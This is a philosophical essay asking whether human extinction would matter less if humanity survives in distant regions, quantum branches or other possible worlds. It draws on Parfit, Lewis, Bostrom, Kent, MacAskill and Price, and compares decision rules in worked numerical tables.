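Knobe and colleagues discuss the ethics of an infinite universe using the example of a novelist deciding whether to work on his book or watch television. Whichever he chooses, infinitely many people exactly like him will work and infinitely many will watch television, so he might conclude that his choice doesn't matter. To see whether he would be right, Knobe and colleagues distinguish several reasons people have for caring about what they do.

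Some concerns are about oneself. A woman who wants to go jogging wants to do it herself, and joggers in distant regions do not satisfy that desire. Much of the fear of extinction is of this kind, because people are afraid of dying themselves, and an infinite universe does not change that fear.

Other concerns are about particular people or things. A father who sees his daughter crying runs to comfort her, although infinitely many identical girls are crying for the same reason. She is the one he cares about, so he does not feel that he is helping a negligible fraction of them. Likewise, people who dread extinction because it would destroy their grandchildren, their city or their church have no reason to dread it less, even if humanity survives elsewhere.

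An infinite universe poses a greater problem for people who care about a total. Someone who gives to a bird charity to increase the number of goldfinches in the universe cannot succeed if that number is already infinite, and the same is true of increasing total happiness. But one can still add happiness in one place without removing any elsewhere, and Knobe and colleagues ask whether that might be all such a person really wants. They think a modified utilitarianism could work this way. The difficulty is also not specific to extinction, because if infinite totals made it pointless to save humanity, they would make it just as pointless to give a hungry person a meal.

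Finally, some people value things for being unique. A collector may prize a painting because there is nothing else like it in the world, and an environmentalist may want to protect a herd because it is the last of its species. In an infinite universe, neither the painting nor the herd is literally unique. But the collector and the environmentalist could reply that it is enough to be the only one within 10¹⁰⁰ parsecs, which is far beyond the roughly 10¹⁰ parsecs we can observe.

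This reply works better for paintings than for humanity. One reason to care whether a painting is the only one nearby is that people here could never see another if it were lost. After human extinction, nobody would be here to miss humanity. If our uniqueness matters, it is more likely because the universe would contain nothing of our kind without us, which is false if the universe is infinite.

Parfit (2017) writes in *On What Matters* that if we are the only rational beings in the universe, it matters even more whether we have descendants or successors. It follows that our survival would matter less if there were rational beings elsewhere. But "even more" suggests that our survival would matter a good deal in either case, and Parfit does not say how large the difference is.

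Knobe and colleagues reach a similarly limited conclusion. They think our concern about extinction probably mixes several beliefs, desires and emotions, and that an infinite universe should weaken only some of them. They leave open whether our overall attitude should change much. That depends on which concerns carry the most weight, so it helps to look at the reasons philosophers have given for thinking extinction especially bad.

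### Killing 99% and killing everyone

Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that a nuclear war that killed everyone would be much worse than one that killed 99% of people, although he expects most people to disagree. His reason is that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If this possible history were a day, civilisation so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

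Parfit expects two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would point to the vast amount of happiness that killing everyone would prevent. Other people see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care more about what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts and progress towards a wholly just worldwide community. They would point out that the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie in future centuries. Parfit has particularly high hopes for non-religious ethics, which he says many people have studied systematically only since about 1960.

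Utilitarians add up the value of lives, so in their view survival elsewhere does little to make extinction here less bad, just as prosperity in Norway does not make a famine in Sudan less bad.

Survival elsewhere matters more to those who value ideal goods. If humanity flourishes elsewhere, someone there will prove the great theorems and compose the great music. People who care only that humanity achieves these things at some point need not think that extinction here prevents it. Someone could answer that each achievement is valuable wherever it occurs, but they would then need to explain why a second proof of the same theorem is worth having. Justice is different, because a just community on a distant planet does justice only to its own members.

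Both groups assume that the surviving 1% will recover, so neither has a strong reason to want the plague's ten thousand survivors to live on. Anyone still sure that their survival would be better than extinction must have some other reason.

### The value of humanity itself

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick contrasts two answers to the question of why we should ensure humanity's long-term survival. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which he defends, is that humanity itself has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that we should therefore try to sustain it, much as we try to preserve natural wonders. Mogensen describes this as conserving something valuable that already exists, in contrast to adding more flourishing lives. Frick's view appeals to people who see no reason to create happy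 people as such but would still regret the end of humanity.

The final value of humanity's existence gives degraded survival an advantage over extinction that does not depend on how well people live. Ten thousand hungry people keep humanity in existence just as ten billion comfortable people do. Suppose that humanity's existence is worth 10 and the lives in a degraded future are worth −5 in total. If there is only one world, survival is worth 5 and extinction 0, so survival is better. But if humanity's survival elsewhere already secures all 10, survival here adds only the −5, and extinction here is better.

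With these numbers, survival elsewhere reverses the ranking whenever the lives are worth between −10 and 0. If they are worth more than 0, survival here is still better than extinction, though by less, and if they are worth less than −10, it was already worse. The argument therefore matters most for futures in which life is somewhat bad, because there the mere existence of humanity could otherwise have made survival better than extinction.

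It can also change which policy a government should choose. Policy A gives humanity a 40% chance of survival, while policy B guarantees it. Leaving aside the value of humanity itself, if B's degraded outcomes, which make up 62% of the total, are worth −5 instead of 5, then A is worth 40 and B is worth 38 − 3.1 = 34.9.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---:|---:|
| One world: multiply the 10 by the probability of survival | 40 + 4 = 44 | 34.9 + 10 = 44.9 |
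| Everett: survival in any branch secures the whole 10 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 34.9 + 10 = 44.9 |

In a single world, B is slightly better because it guarantees that humanity survives. On Everett's theory, if the outcome depends on branching, humanity survives somewhere under either policy, so A is better by 5.1, even though the same people live in the same conditions.

All this assumes that the value of humanity counts once, however many branches or regions contain it. If each branch's humanity has its own value of 10, we should multiply by branch weight as before, and the totals return to 44 and 44.9. Comparisons with other things people try to conserve support both views. Most people would think it wrong to burn a great painting even if an identical one hung in an unreachable gallery. But the death of a herd is a smaller loss if the species has other herds.

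On Everett's theory, almost any danger of the branching kind leaves survivors in some branch. So if the value of humanity's existence counts only once, a policy that cut the surviving weight from 99% to a trillionth would not reduce that value. But someone who values humanity and believes there is only one world wants its survival to be as likely as possible, and it would be strange if learning about Everett's theory made them indifferent to losing nearly all of the weight. They could say that they wanted a high probability only as a means to humanity's existing at all, which Everett's theory guarantees. That is consistent, but it probably misdescribes what most people who value humanity want.

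### Our own history and projects

One could also object that we want this humanity to survive, with its own history and projects. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2024) offers a reason to think so. He uses "afterlife" to mean the continued life of other people after one's own death. He argues that this afterlife matters to us in its own right, and also because many other things will keep mattering to us only if we are confident of it.

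Suppose a scholar spends forty years compiling a dictionary for later generations. If she learns that everyone will die when she finishes, her work may seem pointless. The survival of identical people in a distant region would be little comfort, because they have their own dictionary, compiled by her duplicate, and hers will never reach them. If she wanted only for some such dictionary to exist and have readers, their survival would fulfill her wish. But she probably wanted to contribute to a tradition, which requires later people to receive what she hands down.

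This seems a good reply for distant regions and Lewis's worlds, but it gives only qualified support to degraded survival. The essay *‘Humanity’* notes that Frick ends by asking what the survival of humanity consists in, without giving a positive answer. The essay suggests that few people, when pressed, think humanity is simply all the humans who are alive. We treat it almost as a corporate entity, independent of its parts. A company can cease to exist while all its former employees are still alive. Similarly, if the plague's survivors forget how to read, they will have no more use for the dictionary than strangers in a distant region.

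The survivors would still be our descendants and might keep some of our songs and stories, but a stagnant society that maintained its libraries would have a much better claim to be carrying on our projects. So anyone who appeals to our history to argue that survival elsewhere is no consolation must also ask how much of that history a degraded future would preserve, because on this argument it isn't enough that the survivors are human.

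On Everett's theory, the appeal to our own history is weaker, because people in other later branches share that history. They can read the dictionary that this scholar has already compiled. If she keeps working after the branches split, no one will read the pages she adds in a doomed branch, and anything else people begin there will also be lost. But shortly after the split, people in surviving branches still have nearly all of humanity's accumulated work. Anyone who cares about this particular humanity therefore has more reason to take comfort from surviving branches than from distant duplicates, at least if those branches have substantial weight.

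### The charge of indifference

If survival elsewhere can make extinction here less bad, then a rescue elsewhere might seem to make it less bad to let someone drown here. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Adams raised a similar worry about Lewis's modal realism, which holds that every possible evil occurs in some world. Adams asked what could then be wrong with bringing about an evil here, since it will occur in another world if not in this one. Miller explains the objection as the charge that nothing we do could change the overall amount of good.

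Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, discusses a more detailed version by Mark Heller. A child called Righty is drowning, and Roz, the only person who can save her, could do so easily. Obviously she must. Heller adds that on a distant planet Lisa is the only person who can save another drowning child, Lefty. Whether each woman attempts a rescue depends on the spin of an electron in her brain, and the laws of nature ensure that the two electrons always have opposite spins. Lisa will therefore save Lefty if and only if Roz lets Righty drown.

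Exactly one child drowns whatever Roz chooses, so Heller thinks she may have no clear obligation to save Righty. In his view, modal realism puts everyone in this position, because whatever you do, a counterpart in another world does the opposite. Since we clearly are obliged to save drowning children, he concludes that modal realism is false.

Vacchablogga's *Deriving an ‘is’ from an ‘ought’* (2024) objects to drawing a conclusion about what exists from a premise about what we ought to do. That may be a fair objection to how Heller tries to refute modal realism, but it doesn't help someone who already believes in many worlds decide whether to save the child.

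Lewis (1986) answers the charge in "A Road to Indifference?", a section of *On the Plurality of Worlds*. He accepts that no act can improve the whole collection of worlds, and he thinks it futile to want that collection to be different. But most of our desires are not about the whole collection. Someone who wants to win a lottery, for example, knows that somebody will win it and wants to be that person. Lewis thinks the problem arises only for an especially pure kind of utilitarian, one who wants to maximise the total good regardless of where it occurs or who enjoys it.

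Lewis, who was not this kind of utilitarian, thought of morality in terms of loyalty, honour and solidarity, which give us reason to save the child in front of us. *What Would Lewis Do?* quotes his remark that "an ethics of our own world is quite universalistic enough". He suspected that even this was too universalistic, because following it would betray our particular affections.

Cresswell finds this a strange claim about morality. It reminds him of people who respond to poverty in distant countries by saying that we are responsible for our own. He thinks Lewis doesn't need this claim. For a modal realist, saying that your counterpart saves the child in another world just means that you could have saved her. That doesn't excuse letting her drown, since you can be blamed only if you could have saved her. What you ought to do depends on which of the worlds open to you is best, and you can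 rank them without settling what possible worlds are.

This defence does not extend to the other theories. Everett's branches and the regions of an infinite universe are supposed to be parts of the actual world, and statements about them do not describe what might have happened here. Cresswell accepts that the charge of indifference would succeed if disconnected parts of the actual world realised every possibility.

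He probably concedes too much. Hill points out that your choice does not cause your counterpart's choice, so your rescue means that one more child lives whether or not she saves one too. Hill compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. Most philosophers think you should take both boxes, because your choice cannot change what is already in them. Those who would take only the closed box can resist Hill's reply, and Hill does not take a side.

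The reply has a further difficulty under modal realism. If the collection of worlds could not have been different, it is unclear what it would mean for one more child in it to live. Hill has to appeal to impossible worlds to make sense of this. An infinite universe doesn't have this problem. Its regions develop independently, so a rescue here adds one survivor without removing any elsewhere. Knobe and colleagues conclude that a person does the right thing by increasing the happiness of a finite group of people while affecting nobody else. Heller's case seems troubling only because the linked electrons make each rescue cause another child's death, and nothing comparable links the regions of an infinite universe.

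On Everett's theory, our acts also change what happens in later branches. If Roz's decision depends on the spin of an electron, she will save Righty in some branches and not in others. But the weights of these branches need not be equal, and most decisions are not much like tossing a coin. A person who has firmly decided to help will probably do so in branches with nearly all of the weight. A fence around the lake would reduce the weight of the branches in which anyone falls in. The weighted amount of good across all later branches therefore depends on what people do.

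The determinism of Everett's universe gives believers in many worlds no special reason to be indifferent to extinction here. The universe's present state does fix all the later weights, including those that depend on our decisions. But the problem of how choices can matter if physical laws determine them would arise in the same way in a single world governed by Newton's laws.

### Living in one's own world

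Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, ends a series of essays on quantum physics with practical advice. He grants that some worlds are horrible and that we can never affect them, but he compares them to the horrible things that happened in the twelfth century, which are not our responsibility because they are already over. He suggests thinking of every world that is not in our future as part of a "generalized past", and living in our own world.

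If everything possible happens somewhere, people who work to prevent extinction save only their own part of reality. Some believers in many worlds find this deflating and hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's urgent calls to save the world. From an impartial point of view, it may seem no better for good outcomes to happen here than elsewhere, so wanting to live in a good part of reality looks self-interested.

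The comparison with the past partly answers this objection. An impartial person can believe that the victims of a twelfth-century famine matter as much as anyone alive today and still spend all her money on living people, because she cannot help the dead. She can likewise believe that people in separated branches matter just as much, while acting only where she can make a difference. She focuses on her own branch because she can affect it, whereas Lewis thought that we owe more to our own world than to others.

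But judging our options sometimes requires knowing about things we cannot change. An environmentalist with enough money to save one herd has reason to ask whether the species survives on a continent she will never visit. Similarly, someone who thinks that a second humanity would add no value to the first must ask whether humanity exists elsewhere before deciding how much a miserable remnant here is worth. Yudkowsky himself once recalled that believing in a very large universe had converted him to average utilitarianism, on which the value of adding a life depends on how well everyone else lives. If such a view is correct, ignoring the rest of reality can lead us to choose wrongly here.

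On Everett's theory, a government that follows the advice to live in its own world is still responsible for all the branches that come after its choice. When it chooses between policies A and B, those branches are all in its future and not in the "generalized past", including the ones in which humanity flourishes and the ones in which it dies out.

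## Do copies of the same lives add value?

Utilitarians who think survival elsewhere does little to make extinction here less bad are assuming that the lives elsewhere differ from ours. Suppose a distant planet has an exact duplicate of our civilisation, with the same future we would have had. If ours disappears, people there will still feel every joy we would have felt and make every discovery we would have made. It is then less obvious that the universe has lost much.

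### Exact copies, near copies and diverged histories

Two lives are exact copies if the two people always have the same experiences. Near copies differ only in details too small to matter to anyone, such as the shade of a leaf. Two histories have diverged once the differences affect how people live or which children they have.

An infinite universe probably supplies all three, including infinitely many exact copies of each of us. In *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, Yudkowsky reports Tegmark's estimate that your nearest duplicate is, on average, at most 10^(10^29) metres away. This assumes that only finitely many possibilities can be repeated. According to *How many thoughts are there?* (2013), we could think infinitely many thoughts, and Tegmark's argument fails if there are also infinitely many possible lives. Near copies are easier to find. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value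 in an Infinite Universe*, allows each particle to be out of place by a trillionth of a proton's radius, which nobody would notice.

In Everett's universe, copies of a life tend to stay exact only briefly. If a measurement on Mars splits the world, people on Earth may have the same experiences in both branches until the news arrives. A plague that kills everyone in one branch but not in another makes the histories diverge drastically. Some of Lewis's worlds differ from ours only in a distant galaxy, and those worlds contain exact copies of everyone on Earth.

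### A hundred identical simulations

The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, asks you to imagine that you and all other humans live in a computer simulation. A hundred copies of it run on servers scattered across the universe. They do not communicate, but they started with the same code and data and leave nothing to chance, so they will stay in step until the universe ends. The organisation that maintains the servers has nearly run out of money, and you may choose what it does:

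- Option 1: it shuts down 99 copies and keeps the last one running until the universe ends.
- Option 2: it bets its remaining money at odds of 99 to 1. If it wins, all hundred copies continue, and if it loses, they all stop.

The bet is fair, so it has a 1% chance of success, and the expected number of surviving copies is one under both options. Someone who counts each copy in full should therefore be indifferent between them. Dai prefers option 1 and guesses that most people would too. He attributes this to the intuition that destroying extra copies of me does little harm as long as one lives on, which he calls "identical copy immortality". He thinks the same intuition explains why we see little value in an AI filling the universe with copies of a single blissful mind.

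The preference is weaker evidence than it seems. If the servers ran a hundred entirely different civilisations, many people would still rather save one for certain than accept a 99% risk of losing them all, so the preference may just reflect caution. A commenter on the essay replies that this caution needs explaining. We are cautious with money because the first hundred dollars do more for us than the last hundred, but it is unclear why the first simulation would matter more than the last. One possible reason is the final value that Frick sees in humanity's existence, which could count once even if every copy's happiness counts in full.

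Another comment contains a better test for extinction. Suppose someone else is running fifty more copies and will certainly keep them going. At least one copy is then safe whatever you choose, so it seems more reasonable to be indifferent between the two options. The commenter adds that some copies are always safe in a large enough universe, and then considers a third option, which is to turn off all the servers and spend the money on having a good time. Of the three options, this is the one that resembles extinction here with duplicates elsewhere. If extra copies add nothing, it is no worse than the other two. The commenter finds that conclusion absurd, and most people would probably agree.

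Dai himself notices that the intuition is weaker for copies of us in quantum branches, and weaker still for those in other possible worlds. He knows of no theory that explains why.

### One pain or two

Perhaps copies add value only if they add experience. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. He leaves aside whether there would be one person or two.

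Bostrom defends Duplication by considering what Unification implies. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so the pain would be no reason to avoid making the copy. Torturing someone would also add no pain if a brain in the same state already existed somewhere. In an infinite universe, every possible brain state exists whatever we do, so Unification would mean that nobody could ever cause pain or pleasure.

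He also has an argument that does not rely on moral intuitions. Astronomers have measured the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will read 3.1 by chance even if 2.7 is correct. We can still trust our reading, because far more observers read 2.7 if that is the true temperature. But if identical experiences merge into one, each possible experience of reading 2.7 or 3.1 occurs exactly once whatever the temperature is, so our measurement is no evidence of the true temperature. This is a good reason to believe that copies have experiences of their own, but it does not show whether those experiences add value.

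Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, defends the opposing view. He imagines that you and your duplicate lie unconscious while someone exchanges your bodies piece by piece. You don't seem to change places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have done so. Zuboff concludes that one person was in both places all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whichever person we assign them to. Even if Zuboff is right about persons, one person could have the same pain twice.

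The best argument for ignoring copies may be that they are hard to count. Bostrom imagines a conscious computer made of copper wires. Someone draws an imaginary plane along the middle of each wire, which changes nothing, then inserts insulation there and pulls the two halves apart. Two computers are now running the same program, and according to Duplication they have two streams of experience. Bostrom thinks the second stream begins with the insulation, because each half could then compute independently if it received different inputs.

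But insulation can be imperfect, and Bostrom sees no sharp point at which one mind becomes two. He accepts that there could be a fractional quantity of experience, such as 0.85 of a mind. The quantity of a pain could then fall from 1 unit to 0.3 without the pain feeling any milder, just as there is less pain when one person has it than when two do. This is odd but coherent, and it fits the idea that branch weight is a generalised way of counting experiences.

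### Alice's life, many times over

In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) imagines that Alice, Bob and many other 21-year-olds are dying of a disease that has left their brains intact. Scientists can scan their brains and continue their lives in sealed computer simulations, which nobody outside will ever observe. They can simulate N different people once each, or simulate Alice N times with exactly the same surroundings and random events. If each life has value V, the total is N × V either way, so the scientists should simulate Alice N times, because that requires only one scan.

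Kent distinguishes two reasons to resist this. Replication futility is the view that simulating Alice N times is no better than simulating her once. Replication inferiority is the view that simulating Alice N times is worse than simulating N different people. Someone can accept replication futility and still believe that each Alice has her own experiences, if they think repeating those experiences adds nothing to the universe.

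Kent finds it hard to reject inferiority, the view that copies of a life add less value than different lives would. If someone promised him an extra year of simulated life, he would be little more grateful to learn that they would also run identical copies of it. But he has trouble justifying this. We value the eleventh orange less than the first because we tire of oranges, whereas no copy of a person, say Alice, remembers the other copies. Fairness is another possible reason, since Alice gets N lives while other possible people get none. That supports choosing different people when we can, but it doesn't make a second Alice worthless when the alternative is nobody.

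Kent also cites Parfit, who thought that dividing into two people would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though it would double the years he had left. Kent reads this as leaning towards futility, although Parfit mainly wanted to show that division is not like death.

Schwitzgebel argues that repetition is not futile, using the story of a goldfish that swims around a ring-shaped pool every two minutes. Unlike a real goldfish's memory, its memory lasts only thirty seconds. It meets the same reeds and the same other fish on every lap, and enjoys them each time as if they were new. Stopping it would deprive it of something good, however many identical laps it had already completed. Schwitzgebel concludes that a second run of the universe's whole history would add value too. He grants that the first time may be special, so two runs might be worth less than twice as much as one.

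The goldfish already exists and wants to keep living, so the story supports protecting existing people better than it supports creating copies. But extinction usually kills existing people who want to live, so even someone who accepts futility for future generations should hesitate to accept it for existing people.

### The cost of ignoring copies

A believer in replication futility has to say when two lives stop being copies. Suppose a single point in the second Alice's field of vision briefly changes shade. If any difference makes hers a separate life, that flicker adds as much value as a whole life. Kent thinks tiny differences should change the value of lives only slightly, so N near copies should be worth at most a little more than N exact ones. This view requires a measure of how similar two lives are. Kent wonders whether one worker ant's life differs significantly from another's.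 He suggests treating any two people alive today as infinitely dissimilar, and warns that other measures may be thinly disguised attempts to dehumanise some group.

That warning applies to degraded survival. Kent suggests that lives barely worth living may be so similarly drab that a huge number of them is worth much less than the sum of their individual values. If this is true of the plague's survivors, their 400 million lives at +1 are worth less than 400 million, even if nobody like them exists in any other world. But people who live on very little still have their own friendships, quarrels and griefs, which outsiders easily overlook.

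Ignoring copies also fits badly with branch weights if a weight is something like a number of copies. A branch with 99% of the weight would then count no more than one with 1%, because its additional copies would add nothing. The totals for policies A, B and C would return to 100, 105 and 50, as when each outcome is counted once. Carroll's derivation of the weights, in which an observer wonders which branch she is in, also faces a problem if identical experiences merge. If her two successors share a single experience, it is unclear what she is wondering about. A believer in Everett's theory could treat weight as a degree of care rather than a number of people, but would then have to explain why additional weight matters when additional copies do not.

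How copies affect the comparison between extinction and hellish survival depends on how much a second copy counts. Suppose a good civilisation worth 100 and a hellish one worth −50 each have one exact copy elsewhere.

| How much a second copy counts | Loss if the good civilisation ends here | Gain from preventing the hellish one here |
|---|---:|---:|
| In full | 100 | 50 |
| Half | 50 | 25 |
| Not at all | 0 | 0 |
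| Good not at all, suffering in full | 0 | 50 |

If copies count for nothing, it doesn't matter whether the good civilisation ends or the hellish one is prevented. Someone who has already tortured a simulated person could run the program again without making the world any worse. In an infinite universe, where every life has copies, a government would have no reason to prefer any policy to any other. Few people can accept these conclusions, but many who reject them still want to say that a universe full of identical Alices is a waste, which makes the view in the last row of the table tempting.

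### Repeated joy and repeated suffering

If repetition makes good things count for less, but not suffering, extinction becomes more attractive. Suppose degraded survival contains 30 units of good and 25 of suffering, for a net value of 5. If the good counts only half because people elsewhere already enjoy the same goods, degraded survival is worth 15 − 25 = −10. It is worse than extinction if the good loses more than a sixth of its value. Policy A then beats policy B, since it also has more flourishing.

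The philosopher William MacAskill considers this asymmetry in *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft for the research organisation Forethought. He proposes that near copies of a good experience add less and less value, so that their total value approaches a limit. In a simple version, similar experiences with a total welfare of x are worth x/(x + 1). One unit of welfare is then worth 0.5, three units are worth 0.75, and no amount is worth as much as 1.

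MacAskill asks whether suffering should have a limit as well. In his Diverse Hell, Satan tortures an enormous number of people, each in a different way. His Uniform Hell has just as many people, but all of them are exact copies of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. MacAskill thinks Diverse Hell is worse, which suggests that repeated suffering counts for less too, though he finds the intuition less clear than it is for good lives. Repetition within one life sometimes seems to make suffering worse, as when Sisyphus has to push his boulder up the hill for ever, but exact copies know nothing of one another.

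If good has a limit and suffering does not, enough lives with welfare just below zero outweigh any amount of bliss, and so does a tiny chance of a still larger number of such lives. MacAskill shows that one would then have to prefer a billion galaxies of suffering to a future with far more bliss and a tiny risk of creating that many such lives. In an infinite universe, every sort of good may already have reached its limit. If so, even a flourishing future would add some suffering and nothing good, so extinction would be better.

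Limiting how much suffering can count against an outcome leads to a different problem, which MacAskill calls "cheap suffering". Once there is enough suffering of a given kind, adding any amount more makes the outcome almost no worse. A single new life barely worth living can then make up for the added suffering. MacAskill thinks that any view that limits how bad things can get and ranks choices by expected value has similar consequences. He regards this as the strongest argument against his own proposal.

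The asymmetry is easier to defend for some goods than for others. The first expedition to reach the South Pole achieved something that the thousandth did not, while a toothache hurts just as much if millions of people have had one before. Someone who mainly values discovery and art therefore has a reason to discount repeated goods but not repeated pains. Ordinary pleasures are more like the toothache. The goldfish enjoys every lap, and if a sharp stone cut it on every lap, each cut would be bad for it, so it would be arbitrary to discount the repeated laps but not the repeated cuts.

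Unification doesn't support the asymmetry either, because it merges joys and pains alike. So the asymmetry is plausible mainly for achievements, and a stagnant society has few of those anyway. The asymmetry therefore reduces the value of flourishing more than that of degraded survival, and does little to show that the plague's survivors would be better off extinct.

### After the catastrophe

A commenter on Dai's essay points out that exact copies all do the same things at the same time. Dai's organisation can destroy 99 copies and spare one only because it acts from outside the simulations. The plague starts inside our world, so an exact duplicate of our region has the same plague and loses everyone on the same day. The regions where humanity survives were like ours only until something happened differently there.

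An infinite universe would still contain exact copies of the future we would have had if we had escaped. But humanity's survival elsewhere does not by itself provide copies of that future, or of a degraded one. Under policy B, the ten thousand survivors begin with the same memories as people in the flourishing branches, but a winter of hunger makes their lives different. Within a generation, they have children who exist in none of the flourishing branches. Someone who discounts copies therefore has no reason on that account to discount these children's lives, whether they are good or bad.

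## Caring about how outcomes are spread across branches

Someone can count every life in full, wherever it occurs, and still not judge a policy by adding up the results. Suppose a parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will gives more in total and leaves no child with less, but many people would think it worse because it is unfair. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008) that someone who believes Everett's theory could reasonably think about branches the same way. If he is right, the weighted sum doesn't settle which policy is best, and the ranking of extinction and degraded survival may depend on the number of worlds after all.

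### Price's challenge

Price imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg. Surgeons offer to make a mirror-image copy of his left leg and attach it. There is a small risk that he will lose the left leg too, but it seems rational to accept. He then learns that the surgeons will instead copy his whole body, take the good leg from the copy and leave a legless twin in another ward. He is now much less comfortable with the operation, and learning that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight doesn't reassure him.

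In a single world, a patient who takes a small risk and comes through it has harmed nobody, because the unlucky version of him never exists, but on Everett's theory that version does exist. Price's principle, "Where goes ontology, there a possible preference", means that if all the outcomes are real, people can have preferences about the whole collection. Policy C then looks less like a gamble, because compared with policy A it makes people in branches with a tenth of the total weight suffer terribly so that humanity can flourish in other branches with a twentieth.

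Greaves has replied that sharing goods among branches differs from sharing them among people, because an agent's successors are all her future selves. Price answers that decision theory has never required the agent to be present in the outcomes she weighs. A person on her deathbed can still prefer that a child be happy next year, and can weigh the chances of it. Greaves's reply is especially weak for extinction, because most people who might live in later branches are nobody's future selves.

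One could also say that people in low-weight branches count for less. Price asks why they should. In a single world, we pay little attention to improbable victims because we are confident that they won't exist, but in Everett's universe they certainly will. The question is fair for anyone who treats weight as a degree of care, but it doesn't arise for someone who thinks of weight as an amount of something. That person can still care about distribution, because knowing that 10% of what exists is hellish doesn't settle how much flourishing would make up for it.

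Wallace thinks the weighted sum can accommodate much of what Price wants. An agent who particularly dislikes sacrificing some successors for others can give bad outcomes a much lower utility. If hellish survival counts as −100 instead of −50, policy C falls from 40 to 35 and no longer ties with A. (Wallace adds that he doesn't feel inclined to do this himself: "Call me callous.")

This works for someone who minds suffering more than she values happiness, but it doesn't account for the unfairness of the will. However little the parent values the extra $100, six legacies of $1,100 and one of $1,000 are still worth more in total than seven of $1,000. To prefer the equal will, the parent has to treat "$1,000 when the others get $1,100" as a different outcome from "$1,000 when everyone gets the same". Wallace allows this kind of redescription in some cases, but admits that decision theory would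 be impossible if every outcome's value depended on its circumstances.

### Kent's alternative rules

Critics of the Deutsch–Wallace argument have proposed reasonable strategies that violate its conclusion, as *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* notes. Kent defines several, which in plain words are:

- **Worst branch.** Choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Kent calls someone who does this a "Price-Rawlsian", after Price and the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off members of society.
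- **Best branch.** Choose the policy whose best outcome is best. This is the rule of the "future self elitist", who has little interest in mediocre successors.
- **Percentile.** Line up each policy's branches from worst to best, giving each a length equal to its weight, and compare the outcomes a chosen percentage of the way along. The 50th percentile is the median.
- **Majority.** Let each position in the line vote for the policy that gives it the best outcome. Kent calls someone who follows this rule a "future self democrat".

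For the three policies, with flourishing worth 100, degraded survival 5, extinction 0 and hellish survival −50, the rules give these results:

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Weighted sum | 40 | 41.1 | 40 | B, then A and C |
| Worst branch | 0 | 5 | −50 | B, A, C |
| Best branch | 100 | 100 | 100 | All equal |
| 5th percentile | 0 | 5 | −50 | B, A, C |
| 50th percentile | 0 | 5 | 0 | B, then A and C |
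| 58th percentile | 0 | 5 | 100 | C, B, A |
| 61st percentile | 100 | 5 | 100 | A and C, then B |
| Majority | – | – | – | B, A, C |

B wins outright by majority because it gives a better outcome than A or C in the lowest 55% of positions. Between A and C, A is better in the lowest 10% of positions, where C would lead to hellish branches. C is better in the positions from 55% to 60%, where it leads to flourishing, and the two are equal in the rest.

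Percentile rules are very sensitive to the choice of percentage. Moving from the 58th to the 61st percentile takes policy A from last place to joint first. The median is also unaffected by the hellish branches of policy C, and would be even if they had 49% of the weight. But Kent points out that percentile rules require only a ranking of outcomes. Someone who uses the median needs to know that hellish survival is worse than extinction, but not how much worse.

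Majority voting can also produce cycles. Suppose three policies each lead to three outcomes of equal weight, worth 3, 4 and 8 under the first, 2, 6 and 7 under the second, and 1, 5 and 9 under the third. The first beats the second in two of the three positions, the second beats the third in two, and the third beats the first in two. Kent's democrat can use a voting system to pick a winner, but she lacks the consistent ranking that Wallace requires.

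Kent adds tie-breakers to the best-branch and worst-branch rules. When policies have equally bad worst outcomes, the Price-Rawlsian compares the weights of those outcomes, and the elitist does the same when the best outcomes are equal. The elitist therefore ranks policy C first, with 45% flourishing, then A with 40% and B with 38%, which reverses the worst-branch ranking. Kent also describes a "rivalrous" elitist, who wants the best successor to beat the second-best by as much as possible. The rivalrous elitist prefers policy A to B, because the margin is 100 if the other branches go extinct but only 95 if they survive poorly. Kent calls this philosophy ungenerous but coherent.

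Kent does not recommend any of these rules. He argues that people who believe in many worlds can have reasons for following them that people who believe in one world lack. The elitist, for instance, knows that the best successor will exist, whereas someone in a single world can only hope so. Kent compares the problem to parents deciding how to treat their descendants. They may divide an estate equally or according to need, and few people think they could choose between these by logic alone.

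### Extinction under the worst-branch rule

All of these rankings give extinction a value of 0 and rank it alongside the other outcomes. But Price's argument is about fairness between people, and after extinction there is nobody to be treated unfairly. If we leave out the extinct branches and look at the worst branch that still has people, policy A scores 100, B scores 5 and C scores −50, so A is now the best. It has moved ahead of B because the people who would have been poor are absent, even though their lives would have been worth living. The plague's victims have a complaint against policy A, since they were alive when the government chose it, but later generations who never exist do not. A worst-branch rule therefore supports mildly good survival over extinction only if it treats an empty branch as a bad position for someone to be in.

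On either version, the rule ranks extinction above hellish survival, however little weight the hellish branches have. If humanity flourishes under a policy in all but a trillionth of the weight and the rest is hellish, the policy's weighted sum is almost exactly 100. The worst-branch rule scores it at −50 and ranks it below a policy under which humanity dies out in every branch. Reducing the hellish weight to a trillionth of a trillionth would make no difference, because the rule uses weight only to break ties.

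Wallace argues that nobody could follow such a rule, because it requires infinitely precise distinctions between acts. A government can make hellish survival very rare, but it cannot act precisely enough to keep its weight at zero. Kent sees a similar practical problem in finding the worst branch, which requires searching through branches of extremely low weight, and there may be no worst branch if outcomes can be bad without limit.

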